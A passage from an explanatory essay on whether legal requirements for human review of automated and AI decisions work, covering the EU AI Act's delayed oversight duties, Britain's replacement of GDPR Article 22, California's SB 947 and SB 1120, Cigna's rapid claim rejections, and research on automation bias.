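- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
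- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

These provisions directly address the problem of overseers who hold the role without the means to perform it, since they mention information, authority and support. A person with no power to overrule the software would not satisfy them. But neither article specifies how many decisions one person may oversee or how long each review should take, and Article 26 leaves the organization free to arrange its own resources. An employer could train an overseer well, give her a stop button, and then send her so many cases that she never has time to use it. She may also be aware of automation bias and still fail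 to resist it.

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a minimum crew size is its rule on identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification makes it harder for the second person to defer to the first. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, where it would be disproportionate.

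Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect six days earlier moved that date to December 2, 2027, for systems used in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

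The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, so they were less serious than a repeal. The erosion was still unusual, because locomotive firemen and flight engineers had worked for decades before anyone removed them, while the EU postponed the oversight requirement before it took effect. Nobody had to show that the systems were safe without human oversight. The AI Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so the delay probably increases the number of systems that will never have to comply.

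### Britain moves the person to the appeal stage

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and on February 5, 2026, it replaced Article 22 of that law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from banning automated decisions with exceptions to allowing them with safeguards. The government called this a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. In most cases, a company can now let software make significant decisions alone if it tells people about them, lets them object, and has a human reconsider on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

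Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, sets a demanding test for companies that claim a person was involved in a decision. The reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it affects anyone (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the company should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

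This strict test may do less harm to honest reviewing now that the ban is gone. Under the ban, a company whose reviewers were too busy to think had a strong reason to claim that they made the decisions. Now it can admit that the software decides and offer the safeguards instead. The disadvantage is that a person refused a loan has to know about the right to object, and use it.

Many companies may still prefer to describe their software as an aid. In 2024, only 1 percent of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making, as did 10 percent of large ones. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) explains that many organizations call their systems "decision support" because a person remains involved. In financial services, 55 percent of AI uses involved automated decisions, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Automated decisions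 are therefore common or very rare, depending on the definition. Among companies that had adopted AI, 84 percent said they checked its output and 67 percent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't include how many errors the checks found.

The regulator had planned to finish its guidance in summer 2026 and then produce a statutory code that courts must take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still described the guidance as "forthcoming", so companies have the permission while the test is still in draft.

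Separately from the AI Act amendments, the European Commission has proposed a similar change to the original Article 22. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), published by AK Europa, the Brussels office of an Austrian workers' body, describes the change as a move away from the general ban. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention a formality. The proposal does not appear to have become law.

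### California's law on firing by software

California moved the other way, after one failed attempt. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", calling it "overly broad". He objected that it would require businesses to give notice even when they used harmless tools, and that its limits on customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). A narrower bill of the same name, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring or promotion, and it excludes independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). It therefore doesn't protect app drivers who work as contractors, like those in the Uber case.

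If an employer relies "primarily" on software to fire someone, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the software's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that software was the main basis for the decision and that a person reviewed the output. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that analyzes timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the worker's file may find that she was on protected leave.

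The law doesn't clearly require the reviewer to open that file. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to the California Legislature's analysis. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may use either other evidence or the data that produced the output. A reviewer who checked only the same timecards would confirm that the worker was absent but miss the reason. The text also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer can argue that a manager's brief opinion mattered more than the software's score. Employers may do more than the minimum. CDF Labor Law represents employers, and its *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells them that a manager will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews.

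Once someone shows that the employer used software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps the worker because the employer holds the records. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it costs $25. An employer who considered only the penalty would therefore save money by skipping reviews unless the chance of being caught was above 5 percent. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue on their own, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

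California added other requirements that season. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Lawyers cannot hand core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

### Seconds per insurance claim

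In health insurance, a professional's signature can mean little. SB 1120, which the California Medical Association sponsored, lets insurers use software to process requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The decision must take the patient's own medical history into account.

Even before insurers used modern AI, many states required a doctor to review refusals to cover care on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked diagnoses against a list of approved tests and procedures, and the doctors signed the rejections for mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting rather than AI and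 sped up payment for routine tests that patients had already received.

At 1.2 seconds each, the two months of reviews would have taken doctors about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the reviews would have cost $15,000 instead of $3.75 million. Some of these claims may not have needed medical judgment, so spending five minutes on them would have been a waste. But nobody can apply a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds, so for any claim that did need judgment, the doctor's review was a formality. SB 1120 forbids this kind of review more clearly than older laws did, but it sets no minimum time, and a regulator would have to examine the insurer's records to discover a violation.

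### When a reviewer reduces errors

Even a reviewer with enough time may not help. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions. If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time, review lowers the error rate to 6.8 percent. If developers improve the software until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 3 percent. A review requirement that was useful when a system was new can become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewer works just as hard.

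This calculation gives all errors equal weight. A reviewer who wrongly cancels a dismissal usually does less damage than software that wrongly fires someone, so human review of dismissals may be worth keeping even if it increases the total number of errors.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. Most of these experiments tested people who received advice, not overseers who could be disciplined for a mistake, so professionals who are held accountable may check more carefully than the participants did.

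Even experienced professionals follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 45 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced classified only about 20 percent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

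Training also failed to prevent automation bias in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone. But the result casts doubt on the AI Act's reliance on trained overseers, especially since errors in half the cases should be easier to notice than the rare errors of a good system.

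In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he thought, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employees who use them. The economist Johannes Walter similarly wrote in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". The evidence supports Green's doubts about people who approve recommendations quickly. There is less evidence for his doubts about reviewers who gather facts the software never had, such as a manager who finds a record of protected leave, because few experiments give people such facts.

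### Will oversight decay as operator mandates did?

People who expect human oversight of AI to weaken can point to the same incentive that led railroads and airlines to cut crews. Each review costs money, and most reviews change nothing. Oversight can also weaken faster with software. Railroads had to negotiate with unions and aircraft manufacturers had to certify new types, but a company can double the number of automated decisions without hiring another reviewer or asking anyone's permission. The reviewer then has half as much time for each decision, much as a pharmacist has less time for each prescription when the employer adds technicians.

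AI agents make human oversight harder still because they carry out tasks in many steps, and a person can't practically approve each one. The British regulator has cited human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Somebody then has to decide which actions are high-risk, and a company that finds approvals slow will want to classify few actions that way.

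Decay is easier to detect in software than on a ship, which keeps no reliable record of whether the lookout was looking. A computer can record how long a reviewer had a case open and how often she overruled the recommendation. Cigna's 1.2-second figure became known because the company had such records. If the law required companies to keep these records and hand them over, regulators could find cursory reviews without waiting for an accident. SB 947 requires a notice that a human reviewed the decision, but not a record of how long the review took.

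Oversight requirements also lack the defenders that crew rules had. Pilots and firemen fought for their own jobs, but a personnel manager who reviews dismissals has other work and might be glad to lose the task. The people oversight protects are scattered among many employers and lenders. They can still organize, as the French drivers did, and SB 947 passed the state Senate 28 to 10, according to Senator McNerney's office. Doctors and lawyers have much stronger organizations, so requirements for a licensed professional are more like the old crew rules. Because these professionals want to keep the work, such requirements are also likely to raise the old suspicion that a safety rule protects jobs.

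General laws cover many industries, so no single employer can bargain them away. But this also gives every industry they cover a reason to lobby against them, and one set of amendments can affect all of those industries at once, as the EU's delay affected hiring, credit and policing.

Others expect oversight to last because people want a human to answer for important decisions. In a British government survey, 91 percent of adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. This concern is a good reason to think politicians will keep some form of oversight, but it doesn't ensure that the human overseer can do the job. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people placed in automated systems often absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision. The prosecution of Uber's safety driver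 fits her description.

Liability also does not require a person to approve each decision. The GDPR and SB 947 both penalize the company, and prosecutors fined Cruise when its cars had no drivers. The wish to be heard by a person is harder to satisfy without human involvement, but the British approach shows that a person can hear the case after the decision. The weakness of this approach is that few people appeal. In 2022 patients and doctors appealed only about 10 percent of private Medicare insurers' advance refusals to cover treatment, according to KFF, the health policy organization. The insurers at least partly reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so most of the other refusals may have been correct, but many probably were not.

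Green would replace routine human review with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it and present evidence that any proposed human oversight worked. The public would then review the plan. Gathering that evidence would be practical for large systems because they make so many decisions. If reviewers reduced the error rate from 5 to 4 percent, a study with the usual statistical standards could detect the change with about 6,700 reviewed decisions and 6,700 unreviewed ones. At Cigna's reported rate, that many claims would arrive in about three days. Independent experts would have to establish the right answer for each case, which would be expensive but far easier than waiting for millions of train trips.

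Testing suits a national insurer better than a small employer that dismisses five people a year. Good average results also don't help a worker on protected leave whom the software flags by mistake. And companies can neglect audits as easily as they neglect human review. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and each employer judges that for itself.
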